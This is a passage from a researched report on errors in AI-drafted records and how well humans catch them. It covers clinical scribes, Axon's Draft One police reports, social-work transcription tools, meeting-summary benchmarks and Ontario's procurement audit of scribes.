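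The model in this trial drafted from the hospital record. A scribe that works from speech would have fewer written abbreviations to expand, but it also has to choose between similar-sounding terms. A doctor who overlooks a wrongly expanded abbreviation might also overlook cetirizine in place of Cetraben, a substitution Fox and colleagues found in their census.

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, also studied drafts that a model made from hospital records. Six emergency physicians in Seoul each wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases in a simulated records system, without AI help. After an hour's break, they wrote notes for the same cases again, in a different order, by editing AI drafts. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.0 seconds.

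That comparison favoured the AI drafts because the physicians had already seen every case. They could edit faster the second time and were better able to notice anything wrong.

The researchers looked for errors in the 50 drafts and found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it. The one who left it in was the least experienced, which fits the pattern among Dratsch's radiologists, although one person's mistake proves little about experience. One invented detail is also too few to estimate a catch rate reliably. If each physician had only a 60% chance of catching such an error, at least five of the six would still catch it nearly a quarter of the time.

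Three other physicians rated all the notes without knowing how each had been written. They gave the unedited drafts slightly higher marks than the edited ones for correctness (4.45 against 4.38 out of 5) and completeness (4.34 against 4.23). Editing made these notes shorter and tidier, but the raters did not judge them more accurate or complete. The differences are small, the raters agreed poorly about correctness, and both differences were no longer statistically significant when the researchers used only each rater's first 50 cases.

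The edited notes also resembled the drafts more closely than they resembled the notes the same physicians had written earlier without AI. On a 0-to-1 measure of shared wording, they scored 0.83 against the drafts and 0.69 against the earlier notes. One of the six physicians was an exception, but for the others the draft largely determined what the final note said and, presumably, what it left out.

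### Whether omissions are harder to notice

O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions may be harder to notice than invented details, because nothing on the page draws a doctor's attention to what is missing.

Raka and colleagues also argue from the generation effect, the finding that people remember information better when they have produced it themselves than when they have only read it. A doctor who writes her own note has to go back over the visit, decide what mattered and put it in order. Reading a fluent draft takes much less effort and may not bring back the same details. If she reviews the draft in the evening, it may be the best account of the visit she has, in which case she is checking it against a memory it has shaped.

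Biro's messages contained four planted errors, two wrong statements and two failures to mention something urgent, so they can test whether omissions are harder to notice. At most seven of the 20 physicians caught any one error, and Medical Economics reports that five caught the missed ketoacidosis. Since the physicians caught about a third of the errors on average, they must have caught all four at similar rates. If omissions were much harder to notice, the physicians should have caught clearly more of the wrong statements.

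That evidence is weak for two reasons. First, 20 physicians each reviewed two drafts of each kind, which gave them only 40 chances to catch each kind of error, so a true gap of 20 percentage points could have gone undetected. Second, the physicians didn't have to remember anything, because the patient's symptoms were on the screen. The test is therefore relevant to the argument from attention but hardly to the argument from memory, which matters most when a physician signs a note hours after a visit.

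The omissions in the messages were also unlike most of those in scribe notes. A reviewer needs medical knowledge to recognise ketoacidosis, but only has to remember the conversation to notice that a note lacks the patient's remark about amlodipine. The misspelt drug name may have been unusually hard to spot, since people often overlook spelling mistakes. A different set of four errors could have produced a different result.

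Neither discharge study shows how often reviewers catch omissions. The published results of the paediatric trial cover additions and wrong expansions but give no catch rate for omissions. Song and colleagues found six omissions in their AI drafts and compared these with the notes physicians had written without AI. Of the 36 notes written without AI for those cases, 21 (58%) left out the same item. They did not report how many omissions the physicians restored when they edited the drafts.

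Song and colleagues infer from this that the missing items were unimportant, which is probably true of some. But 15 of the 36 notes included the item, so the physicians disagreed about what mattered, or some of them forgot it. If some forgot, that would be another hint, like the one in Taylor's audit, that doctors and models tend to miss the same things.

The paediatric results suggest that the contrast between omissions and inventions is too simple to explain which errors doctors catch. Doctors caught 82% of one kind of error and 27% of another, though both kinds were visible on the page. They may easily catch an error that conflicts with something they clearly remember, whether it adds a procedure or leaves one out. If so, a surgeon would notice that her note lacks the operation but miss a false "no known allergies" because nothing in her memory contradicts it.

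The claim that omissions are harder to notice than invented details is plausible for scribe notes but unproven. To test it properly, researchers would need to put both kinds of error, matched for severity, into draft notes from visits the reviewers had just conducted. Some reviewers would check the notes immediately and others at the end of the day.

### Warnings, links and other aids

Software companies and hospitals have proposed several ways to help reviewers catch more errors, but there is little evidence that any of them works for AI-drafted notes. Researchers can rarely show that an aid helps clinicians catch more errors if they seldom measure whether clinicians catch them.

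Some experimental evidence supports warnings, though it comes from a different task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with advice from an AI that sometimes erred, and some were warned beforehand that it could make mistakes. Of those warned, 93% said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. The two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, 24.4% and 20.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

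Saying that you noticed some errors is much easier than finding a particular one. Doctors who use scribes already know that drafts contain errors, so a permanent "check for mistakes" banner would add nothing new, and they would probably stop seeing it within a week. A specific warning, such as "this scribe often records planned tests as done", might work better because doctors would at least know which sentences to doubt.

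Some scribes link each sentence of the draft to the passage in the transcript that supports it. This should make inventions easier to catch, because a doctor who clicks on an invented "lungs clear" will find no passage that supports it. Links would help less with a misheard dose, since the transcript contains the same mistake, unless they also play the audio. They don't help with omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. They also help only if the doctor doubts a sentence enough to click on it. Published trials that compare catch rates with and without links are hard to find.

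An automatic checker could remove the need for that doubt by highlighting possibly unsupported sentences and listing possibly missing facts. But doctors might then trust the checker as they trust the scribe, and read only the marked parts. A useful trial would have to count errors in the unmarked text as well, because doctors might catch more errors in the marked parts while missing more elsewhere.

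A compulsory delay, such as a sign button that stays inactive for 20 seconds, doesn't ensure that anyone reads the draft. It would also take up nearly nine of the 18.5 minutes that the GP with 26 patients saves. The delay might be worthwhile if she had to answer a question, such as which medicines she had changed, before seeing the draft. She would then have to recall the plan, which might preserve some of the benefit of writing it. This idea follows from the generation effect, but it needs testing with real notes.

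The Auditor General of Ontario has recommended attestation, in which the doctor confirms that she has checked the note. This makes responsibility clearer, but a signature already means much the same thing. The Romanian staff admitted in a survey that they did not check 30% of their AI outputs line by line. If their software had required a declaration for each document, some might have checked more, but others might have ticked the box as quickly as they now sign.

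The clearest proposal is for training. Raka and colleagues want medical students to hold simulated consultations with an ambient scribe running, then correct drafts containing planted errors. Each student would also estimate how many errors they had caught and compare the estimate with the true number. None of the US medical school curricula they identified specifically covered ambient scribes. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether this training improves error detection. The exercise would at least show students how many errors they had missed, which doctors don't usually find out after signing a real note.

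## Police, court, social-work and meeting records

Defence lawyers have good reason to search police reports for mistakes, which patients rarely do with clinical notes. Ferguson (2025) notes in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official record of an incident and can shape decisions about detention and plea bargains. The Federation of American Scientists explains in *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* that officers who testify months or years later typically rely on their reports for the details.

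Researchers have measured much less in these settings than in medicine. They have timed AI-assisted police reports and asked supervisors to rate them, but no published study seems to count errors in the drafts by comparing them with the camera footage.

### How Draft One works

Axon's Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's body-worn camera and uses a variant of ChatGPT to turn the transcript into a narrative. Draft One does not use the video, so if a man clenches his fists and nobody mentions it, the draft can't include it. A deputy police chief in Anchorage made the same point after a trial of the product there, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that campaigns against the product.

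The draft contains bracketed prompts for details the audio may not supply. A sample in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* includes a prompt for the officer's reason for giving a driver a warning instead of a citation. The officer can fill in each prompt or delete it. According to EFF, which drew on Axon's manuals and public records from police departments, the officer then corrects the draft, signs a statement that they have reviewed it and made it match their recollection, and pastes the text into the report.

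Police departments can also turn on a setting that inserts obvious errors, which the officer has to remove. Finding an absurd sentence requires looking at the draft but not remembering the incident, so an officer could delete it and still miss a wrong street name. The physicians in Biro's message study faced a harder test because their four planted errors were mostly plausible. Axon told the police in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug had let officers get around its checks against submitting unread reports on at least three occasions.

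AI-drafted police reports can include background sound as if it were part of the incident. In Heber City, Utah, *The Princess and the Frog* was playing nearby, and the draft reported that an officer had turned into a frog (Techdirt, *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier*, 2026). Any officer would notice that error, but a line from a television crime drama would be harder to spot if the draft attributed it to the suspect.

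Ordinary speech can be ambiguous too. EFF warns that when someone keeps saying "yeah" to show that they are listening, the software's draft could present this as agreement with what the officer is saying, and even as a confession. EFF does not report an actual case.

### How accurate the reports look, and how long they take

In the most direct test of quality so far, 92 officers of sergeant rank or above rated 80 police reports, 20 of which officers had drafted with Draft One. The American Civil Liberties Union reports that these reviewers had spent an average of 22 years approving reports, yet identified the AI-assisted ones no better than a coin flip. They found no reliable difference in overall quality, but rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. They approved both kinds at the same rate, so a supervisor's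 approval may do little to filter out the less accurate reports.

The accuracy result is statistically fragile. Its p-value was 0.038, so a gap at least this large would appear by chance 3.8% of the time if there were no real difference. But the study compared the reports on six qualities, and with six independent tests and no real differences, at least one would give a result this extreme about 21% of the time. All six estimates went against the AI-assisted reports. If each were independent and equally likely to go either way, all six would point the same way only about 3% of the time. They probably weren't independent, because people who like a report tend to rate it higher on every quality, as some raters of clinical notes did.

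The study also measured perceived accuracy. A supervisor can notice that a report contradicts itself or doesn't read like an eyewitness account, but needs the footage to check whether the suspect said he had been drinking. The results could therefore understate or overstate the true difference in errors.

Axon has run its own double-blind comparison of report quality with outside experts. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer who co-wrote the independent study, told the ACLU that no independent evaluation supports the claims vendors make to police departments.

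The evidence on report-writing time is somewhat stronger. Axon advertises a testimonial from the police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that Draft One cut this time by 82%. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that the figure came from officers' own estimates. *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim in a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. The trial measured the time between starting and filing each report, and found that officers with Draft One were no faster.

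That trial tested an older version of the software, and Adams told KQED that it covered "one agency, about one outcome at one point in time". With only 85 officers, it may also have missed a small time saving. But the Anchorage police found no time saving in their own trial either. A Heber City sergeant says the software he uses saves him six to eight hours a week, which is another personal estimate.

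Axon's newer Form One has a simpler task, filling in details such as names and addresses on police forms. Techdirt, drawing on a Forbes investigation in July 2026, reports that police in Lafayette, Indiana, tested it for seven months. Officers complained in emails that it got names and licence plates wrong even when people had stated them clearly on camera. One said a form he used to complete in 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product. The emails don't show how often the tool makes mistakes, since officers are more likely to write about it when it fails.

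### The missing first draft

After a clinical visit, the audio may be gone while the draft and the signed note survive in the vendor's system. With Axon's Draft One, police often have the footage but not the draft, which disappears when the officer closes the window. An Axon product manager told a roundtable, in remarks published by EFF, that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design". He said the company did not want to create more "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors, who may have to hand relevant records to the defence.

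Another Axon manager compared this to using a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every version of a report they type themselves. EFF objects that an officer's versions all come from one person, whereas Draft One's text comes from a company's software. Anyone with the footage and the final report can find the errors that remain, but without the draft they can't tell whether the software or the officer made them, or how many other errors the officer corrected. An officer who lied could also blame the software.

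The logs are little help because, EFF found, they record when an officer requests a draft, signs the acknowledgement or changes the settings, but not what the officer edits. Departments using Draft One also could not easily list the reports written with it. Lafayette told EFF that it had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it requires a disclosure sentence in each one and could search for the words "Draft One". Axon tracked which reports were written with the product, and exported the data for Frederick when the department struggled to answer a journalist's request.

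### Prosecutors' objections and state laws

Prosecutors worry about officers having to defend AI-written text in court. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told Fortune (2024) that prosecutors never want an officer to testify that "The AI wrote that, I didn't." The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided to refuse any police narrative written with AI help. In its memo, the office left open accepting them once the technology improves. In Santa Clara County, California, the district attorney suggested that officers disclose their use of Draft One in each report, but at least one local department began using the product before Axon had finished the disclosure feature.

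ABC 10 News San Diego's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (September 2026) reports that a small but growing number of Michigan police departments use AI to help write reports, and that the Wayne County prosecutor urges caution.

Utah and California were the first two states to regulate AI-written police reports:

| | Utah, S.B. 180 | California, SB 524 |
|---|---|---|
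| Status | In force since May 7, 2025 | Signed October 10, 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| Department policy on AI | Required | Required |
| Disclosure in the report | Required | Required, with the name of each AI program |
| Officer confirms accuracy | Yes | Yes, by signature |
| First AI draft | No duty to keep it | Kept for as long as the final report |

AGORA's *Utah S.B. 180 (Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence)* shows that Utah's disclosure rule took effect five months before California's governor signed that state's bill, although Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* calls California the first state to require disclosure. California went further than Utah by requiring departments to keep the first draft, and it also requires an audit trail.

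While the California Legislature was considering *SB 524*, EFF argued that Draft One could not comply because it kept no drafts. California departments now need a version that keeps them. The retention requirement in *SB 524* covers only "the first draft created", but an officer can generate a second draft from the same audio. If the officer worked from the second draft, a comparison of the first draft with the final report would count the differences between the two AI drafts as the officer's edits.

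Even so, a California department should have the footage, the AI's draft and the signed report, all of which an auditor needs to calculate a catch rate. Many hospitals lack at least one of the clinical equivalents. An auditor can also use the disclosure sentence to find the reports and draw a random sample, but keeping these records does not oblige anyone to compare them.

A 2026 bill in the Utah Legislature would extend the state's law beyond generative AI and require department policies to list settings that employees may not turn off. If the inserted-error check were listed, officers could not turn it off, but it would still test only whether they had looked at the page.

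### Witness statements, depositions and hearings

A witness statement, unlike a police report, is the witness's own account, and the witness has to sign it. Police in Hertfordshire, England, have tested software called ADA on statements from victims of domestic abuse. An officer interviews the victim by video, and the software transcribes the audio and takes two or three minutes to draft the statement, a risk assessment and a handover summary. The officer checks the statement and agrees the final wording with the victim, who signs it electronically.

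Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, found that the first version's statements had few grammatical mistakes but contained small errors and omissions and often failed to give a clear account of the incident. Their style was mainly academic, with words that witnesses would not normally use. A witness statement should be in the witness's own words, because a court treats it much like spoken testimony and a defence lawyer could ask the witness to explain a word she had never used. Such rewording might be harmless in a clinical note, since doctors routinely turn "tummy ache" into "abdominal pain".

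This requirement even covers swearing. If an abuser swore while threatening the victim, the statement should include the swear words, but according to the evaluation, most transcription tools remove them automatically. An auditor who accepted every reasonable paraphrase would miss both problems.

The victim can correct the draft while her memory is fresh, which few patients can do with a clinical note. But she may not want to at the end of a distressing interview, with an officer waiting. The evaluation's summary doesn't include how many errors victims caught. It reports that extra quality checks offset some of the time savings, and Adams puts the net result at 18.5 more minutes per incident. The summary also reports that the AI helped people who have difficulty writing statements, but that experienced officers wrote better statements than the AI. The developers have since completely revised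 ADA, so these findings apply only to the first version.

UK police forces have since been told to stop using AI for court statements, according to *Police told to hit pause on AI-generated court statements*, a blog post by the compliance company VinciWorks.

Lawyers also use AI to summarise depositions, in which witnesses answer questions under oath before a trial. These summaries should be easy to check, because a court reporter normally produces a certified transcript that both sides can access. But measured error rates for AI summaries of depositions, hearings or client interviews are hard to find. Error rates for clinical summaries are a poor substitute, because different mistakes matter in legal work.

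If a witness says, "I don't remember seeing a knife", and the summary records that she saw no knife, a clinical auditor might class the error as a minor change in certainty. In an assault case, the same error could determine which questions a lawyer asks at trial. Severity grades for legal summaries would have to depend on whether an error could change a charge, a settlement or a verdict, much as clinical grades depend on whether it could change treatment.

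### What social workers have found

Social workers have a strong reason to want these tools. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that they spend at least 68% of their time on text-based work. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), an article about a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, reports that one transcription tool is already in use in 85 UK local authorities.

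For that study, the Institute's researchers conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, and also spoke to managers who buy and evaluate the software. CASCAIDr (2026), a British community interest company, says the work covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland and ran from spring to autumn 2025. The researchers did not compare records with recordings, so the study can show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

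In the most serious example, a draft indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had not mentioned any. According to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, the social worker told the researchers that the statement could have had consequences later if she hadn't checked. Other drafts contained the wrong names or what one worker called "gibberish".

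Some drafts were faithful to the conversation but emphasised the wrong things. In the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described a draft that dwelt on things like the weather and pets, when the social worker needed it to explain that the parents' intense arguments were distressing their child. A manager skimming the file might not reach the arguments. The clinical scheme from Hose and colleagues would class the pets as irrelevant text, which understates this risk.

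A summary's wording can be a fault even when its content is accurate. One social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it, yet every such sentence might pass a test of faithfulness. The wording matters because people who grew up in care sometimes ask to see their files as adults, and the file may be the fullest account of their childhood that exists.

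Social workers varied as much as doctors in how carefully they checked AI drafts. Some compared the draft line by line with what they remembered, and saved no time overall. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring mistakes before pasting the text into the council's system. None said that AI errors had reached their own records, but some had seen errors in their colleagues' records. If such errors are common, some of these social workers are wrong about their own records. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the Institute's finding that social workers nevertheless "assume full responsibility" for these tools.

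Councils have mostly evaluated how much time the tools save. Bruff said this was understandable, because they bought the tools to cope with scarce resources and had to show a return, but it left the frequency of errors unknown. One manager wanted to find out whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. If they did, they would spend the saved time on more conversations, each producing another draft to check.

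Some interviewees who used the tools had stopped working at weekends for the first time in years. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, told the webinar that staff in a pilot had saved up to nine hours a week on paperwork. His council requires staff to edit every note and first-line managers to do an additional check. He said the managers make sure that records are personal to the family and don't look as though AI wrote them. A manager who wasn't at the visit can judge that by reading the record, but can't tell whether the child really said he was afraid of going home.

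Public support for AI summaries depends heavily on whether someone checks them. Jed Meers told the same webinar about an experiment in which English carers read one of three versions of a care assessment: one with handwritten notes, one with an AI summary that a social worker had checked, and one with an AI summary and no mention of a check. Ratings were much lower for the third version. The checked AI summary did better than handwritten notes on whether the process seemed transparent, but worse on privacy and on treating the client as a person. The carers were told that the summary had been checked but not how well, and most councils don't have that information either.

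### How researchers test meeting summaries

Researchers have studied meeting summaries for longer, because they can use meetings that are already public or that volunteers staged. QMSum, a dataset from 2021, has 232 meetings, which include product-design meetings with people playing assigned roles, academic research meetings, and committee sessions of the Welsh and Canadian parliaments. Annotators divided each transcript into topics, wrote questions about it, marked the passages that answered them and summarised the answers. This produced 1,808 pairs of questions and summaries, or about eight per meeting.

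To save work, MeetingBank (2023) uses official minutes as its reference summaries. It covers 1,366 meetings of city councils and similar bodies in the United States, and matches segments of each transcript to the corresponding parts of the minutes. This has the same weakness as treating a doctor's note as correct. Minutes often record a vote but leave out the argument before it, so a more complete summary that includes the argument may get a low score.

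Annotators need error types that fit a conversation among several people. These examples are from an imaginary council meeting about a library:

| Error | What happened | What the summary says |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | Ortiz asked for a delay | Reed asked for a delay |
| Opinion as fact | Reed thought the roof might fail | The roof will fail |
| False decision | Ortiz said they could close on Mondays | The council will close the library on Mondays |
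| False agreement | Reed said "okay, go on" | Reed supported the closure |
| Lost decision | The council voted to wait for a survey | Nothing about the vote |

The false decision is similar to the error in the clinical notes that recorded two possible antibiotics as two prescriptions. Attributing statements to the wrong speaker is a bigger problem in meetings than in most consultations, because a model has to tell many speakers apart. A summary may assign a task to someone who never accepted it.

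TofuEval (2024) had linguists check, sentence by sentence, summaries of 50 conversations from MeetingBank and 50 from broadcast interviews. All five language models tested made many factual errors, and the larger ones were not reliably better. Specialised checkers were better than language models, including GPT-4, at spotting the errors. The language models date from 2023, so these findings may not hold for current ones.

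In 2024, Frederic Kirstein and colleagues labelled 200 machine-written summaries of QMSum meetings for nine types of error, including omissions, irrelevant content and poor structure. They compared the usual automatic scores with human annotations and found only weak to moderate correlations. About a third of the correlations were in the wrong direction, so a summary with more of a given error could receive a better score.

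The group's 2025 work uses a method similar to the fact-by-fact checks of clinical notes. Its system extracts and ranks the facts in a meeting, arranges them in an outline and then writes the summary. This improved the scores for invented content and for omissions by about two points on a five-point scale. The group used an LLM judge it had developed to give those scores, so human reviewers need to confirm the gain. Some of the test meetings were synthetic, with language models playing the participants, because real company meetings are usually confidential. Human raters found these conversations natural but less convincing as spoken language.

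These results are also weak evidence of how accurate the assistants in Microsoft Teams or Zoom are, because researchers have tested models on public and artificial meetings, while most users' meetings are private. Independent error rates for these products in ordinary use are hard to find.

### Disputes, recordings and samples

A wrong record is more likely to come to light if someone affected by it can see it, if the recording still exists, and if somebody checks records that nobody has complained about. The settings differ on all three:

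| Record | Who can dispute it | Whether the recording survives | Whether anyone checks a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical note | The patient, if she reads it | Often deleted | Some hospitals and research teams |
| Police report | The defendant and their lawyer | Footage usually kept for a time; AI draft often lost | No routine public audit |
| Deposition summary | Colleagues who read the transcript | Certified transcript kept | Little published evidence |
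| Social-work record | The client or family, sometimes years later | Depends on the tool and the council | Some councils; many measure only time |
| Meeting minutes | Anyone who attended | Depends on the organiser's settings | Rarely, outside research datasets |

Police reports look the best protected, but only in contested cases, where a defence lawyer can compare the report with the footage. A defendant may accept a plea bargain before anyone has watched the recording, and the report may have influenced the offer. Someone the police stopped but never charged has little reason to ask for the report, though an error about them could stay on file.

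In social work, the people with the most at stake are often the least able to object to errors in the record. A young child can't review a case note, and a parent in a custody dispute may look self-interested when disputing one. If the council has deleted the audio by the time the child asks for the file as an adult, only people who were in the room could contradict it. Errors are easiest to correct in meeting minutes, since several people remember what happened and can reply to the email with the minutes. But they have to read the minutes first, and a participant who gained from a wrongly recorded agreement may not point it out.

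Complaints can't provide an error rate in any of these settings, because people complain only about mistakes they notice. Only checking randomly chosen records can provide one, and such checks are what police forces and councils most clearly lack. PROBabLE Futures' *LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy brief on language models in British policing, calls the effectiveness of human oversight questionable and recommends continuous evaluation. A lack of material is no longer the main obstacle to checking police reports. Palm Beach County could list more than 3,000 AI-assisted reports with a keyword search, and each began with a body-camera recording.

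## What public auditors and regulators have checked

Governments can test ambient scribes before they pay for them or recommend them to doctors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes one such test, in which all 20 products the province later approved made mistakes. England's national rules rely on documents from suppliers and checks by local health organisations.

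### Two recordings, twenty products

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, keeps a list of approved scribes for doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists. The arrangement took effect on April 27, 2025 and runs for three years, according to Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*. Clinicians may also buy products that aren't on the list.

To test accuracy, the agency sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their own software and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from two provincial health bodies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. The auditors did not repeat the test. They read the evaluators' comments on the 20 approved products and counted the errors:

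| Error | Products | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | 9 (45%) | Blood tests nobody had ordered; "no masses found" |
| Wrong drug | 12 (60%) | A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed |
| Missing mental-health details in at least one test | 17 (85%) | Key details of the patient's condition left out |
| Missing mental-health details in both tests | 6 (30%) | The same, in both notes |

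The last two rows describe the same notes. Seventeen products failed at least one of the two tests, and six of those failed both. The auditors' summary chart gives only the six, which makes missing information look like the rarest kind of error. If the chart used the 17, missing information would be the most common kind, as it was in most of the clinical audits.

Second-hand accounts differ in which figure they report. C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) gives 30% in its summary of a meeting where the auditor general, Shelley Spence, presented the findings. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) gives 17 of 20, or 85%. Someone who read only the second account could think the omission rate was nearly three times as high as someone who read only the first.

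Six products failed both tests and 11 failed one, so 23 of the 40 notes (58%) lacked mental-health details.

The choice of figure for missing information also changes how bad the products look overall. All 20 made at least one of the three kinds of error. If 6 is the right figure, at most seven products made more than one kind. If 17 is right, at least nine did.

The auditors don't specify whether one note or both had to contain invented details for a product to count among the nine. If one was enough, between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes (23% to 45%) contained invented details. The 45% in the table is therefore not the chance that a given note contains them.

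### What two recordings can show

The tests on two recordings showed that every approved product could make a mistake of a kind that matters to patients, but two recordings are far too few to estimate how often each product does so. A scribe that invents something in a fifth of its notes would have a 64% chance of inventing nothing in its notes on two recordings, so the 11 products with no recorded inventions may have avoided them by chance.

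The results also depend heavily on what was in the recordings. The auditors don't name the drug or drugs that the software got wrong. If one recording included a drug name that speech recognisers often mishear, that word alone could account for all 12 failures. Draper and colleagues found that some consultations led to many more errors than others, so two other recordings could have produced much better or worse figures.

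The published omission counts cover only mental health, and a product that does well on mental health could still leave out allergies. The auditors also did not publish severity grades or a comparison with notes doctors wrote from the same recordings.

### How an inaccurate scribe could win approval

Supply Ontario chose vendors in two stages. In the first, they had only to declare that they met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. In the second, evaluators awarded up to 530 points:

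| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| Security, including outside audits and risk assessments | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and languages | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
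| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 2% | 6 |

A vendor needed 371 points, or 70%, and no criterion had a minimum score. A scribe that scored zero for accuracy could still get 510 points, and one that scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls could still get 407.

It was much harder to pass without points for presence in Ontario, which covered factors such as local partnerships, ownership and headquarters location. A vendor with no points for it could score at most 371, so it needed full marks for everything else to pass. The system could therefore reject a very accurate scribe from abroad and accept an inaccurate local one. The audit covers only the approved vendors, so it can't show whether this happened.

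The evaluators also didn't see the vendors produce their notes. The vendors signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but the auditors point out that a vendor could have altered a note or run the recording several times. Repeated runs could make a scribe look much more accurate, because a language model's output varies, as Kernberg and colleagues found with ChatGPT. If a scribe invented something in half its drafts, a vendor that ran the recording three times would have at least one draft with nothing invented seven times out of eight, and could submit that one. The auditors don't report that any vendor altered notes or repeated runs, but if some did, the published error counts are too low.

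Supply Ontario checked for bias in a similar way. It asked vendors to describe their procedures for reducing bias but did not require test results, so it could not tell whether a product performed worse for patients with certain accents, for example.

OntarioMD's chief medical officer, Chandi Chandrasena, gave doctors a more reassuring account of the vendor list. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe Vendor of Record (VOR) program created for Ontario doctors* (2025), Chandrasena called it "a curated selection" and mentioned documentation accuracy among the criteria. Accuracy was one of the criteria, but it was worth 4% of the points.

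In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Toronto family doctors who use scribes, put more weight on the province's reliance on vendors' own statements than on the invented details the audit found. For example, 11 of the 20 approved vendors had submitted no outside security audit or certification. Raza and Spithoff are probably right that this finding will stay relevant longer, because new software may fix the errors in those 40 notes, but a buyer who relies on vendors' statements won't know whether it has.

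### What the auditors recommended

Supply Ontario said it agreed with most of the recommendations on scribes, but several of its replies commit it to less than the auditors asked for:

| Recommendation | Supply Ontario's response |
|---|---|
| Give accuracy, security, privacy and bias more weight | Disagrees; considers the combined weights appropriate |
| Set minimum scores for them | Agrees, and mentions security and privacy but not accuracy |
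| Study standards in other jurisdictions | Agrees; will review guidelines from Ontario's own privacy commissioner |
| Make the software require users to confirm that they have reviewed each note | Agrees; will explore with vendors whether this is feasible in future purchases |
| Ask for bias test results, or test for bias | Agrees; will require results from vendors |
| Require live demonstrations | Agrees; will "consider" them |

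When the agency defended the weights, it counted the mandatory requirements from the first stage as well as the points from the second. But vendors met those requirements simply by declaring that they did, so counting them adds no evidence about accuracy.

Live demonstrations seem practical. Canada Health Infoway, a national digital-health organisation, used them to choose vendors for a programme that funds scribe licences for up to 10,000 primary care clinicians, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. An outside advisory group also helped test the products. The programme's evaluation, as presented at the same meeting, covered clinicians' experience. About 90% found the scribe valuable and about three-quarters reported saving time, but the presentation gave no error rate.

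The promise of a feature for confirming review applies to future purchases, so clinicians who use the current vendor list may not get it before the arrangement expires in 2028. Spence's office checks progress on its recommendations after two years and again after five. The list may grow in the meantime, because Supply Ontario (2026) invited new vendors to apply in January, four months before the audit came out.

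### The replies to the audit

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, told reporters that the hallucinations had occurred in testing and not in real-world use (CP24, 2026). The auditors looked at no real patients' notes, but the province then approved the products that had failed, and doctors were using them. In CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, Crawford says scribes save doctors five to seven hours a week, and Spence says her own doctor used one during a recent visit.

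Other critics said the tests were out of date. Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, told Canadian Healthcare Technology that it was "not news" that scribes from 2024 hallucinated, and that newer ones are better. This is a fair objection to quoting the 45% or the 60% as current rates, but Fox and colleagues still found wrong and missing medicines in scribes' notes from the summer of 2026.

The objection that results from 2024 are too old to count against a product also weakens the case for the approved list, which relies on results from that year to recommend products until 2028. Repeating the test on current versions would show whether the results still hold. With 20 products and two recordings, that would mean reading 40 notes.

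Falk also said that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes, and Crawford made the same point. The evaluators judged only drafts, so the audit can't show how many of the wrong drugs a doctor would have corrected. But the critics offered no measurements of this either, and in Biro's experiment with patient messages, physicians missed two-thirds of the planted errors. OntarioMD had issued guidelines telling doctors to check their notes, but Ontario didn't require the software to make doctors confirm that they had checked.

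Some doctors try to prevent errors before the draft is written. Henry Li, the Edmonton emergency physician, told Glauser that he often repeats key details back to the patient. Others spell out medicine names, or give both the brand and generic names. This gives the speech recogniser another chance to identify the drug, and might have prevented some of the 12 wrong drugs in the Ontario test.

### England's supplier registry

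NHS England, which runs England's health service, leaves the testing to others. Its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, tells hospitals and GP practices to audit their clinical documentation continually and to ask suppliers for evidence on errors and omissions. It says they should also collect and analyse their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It suggests asking suppliers how long they keep the audio, transcripts and final outputs for audit.

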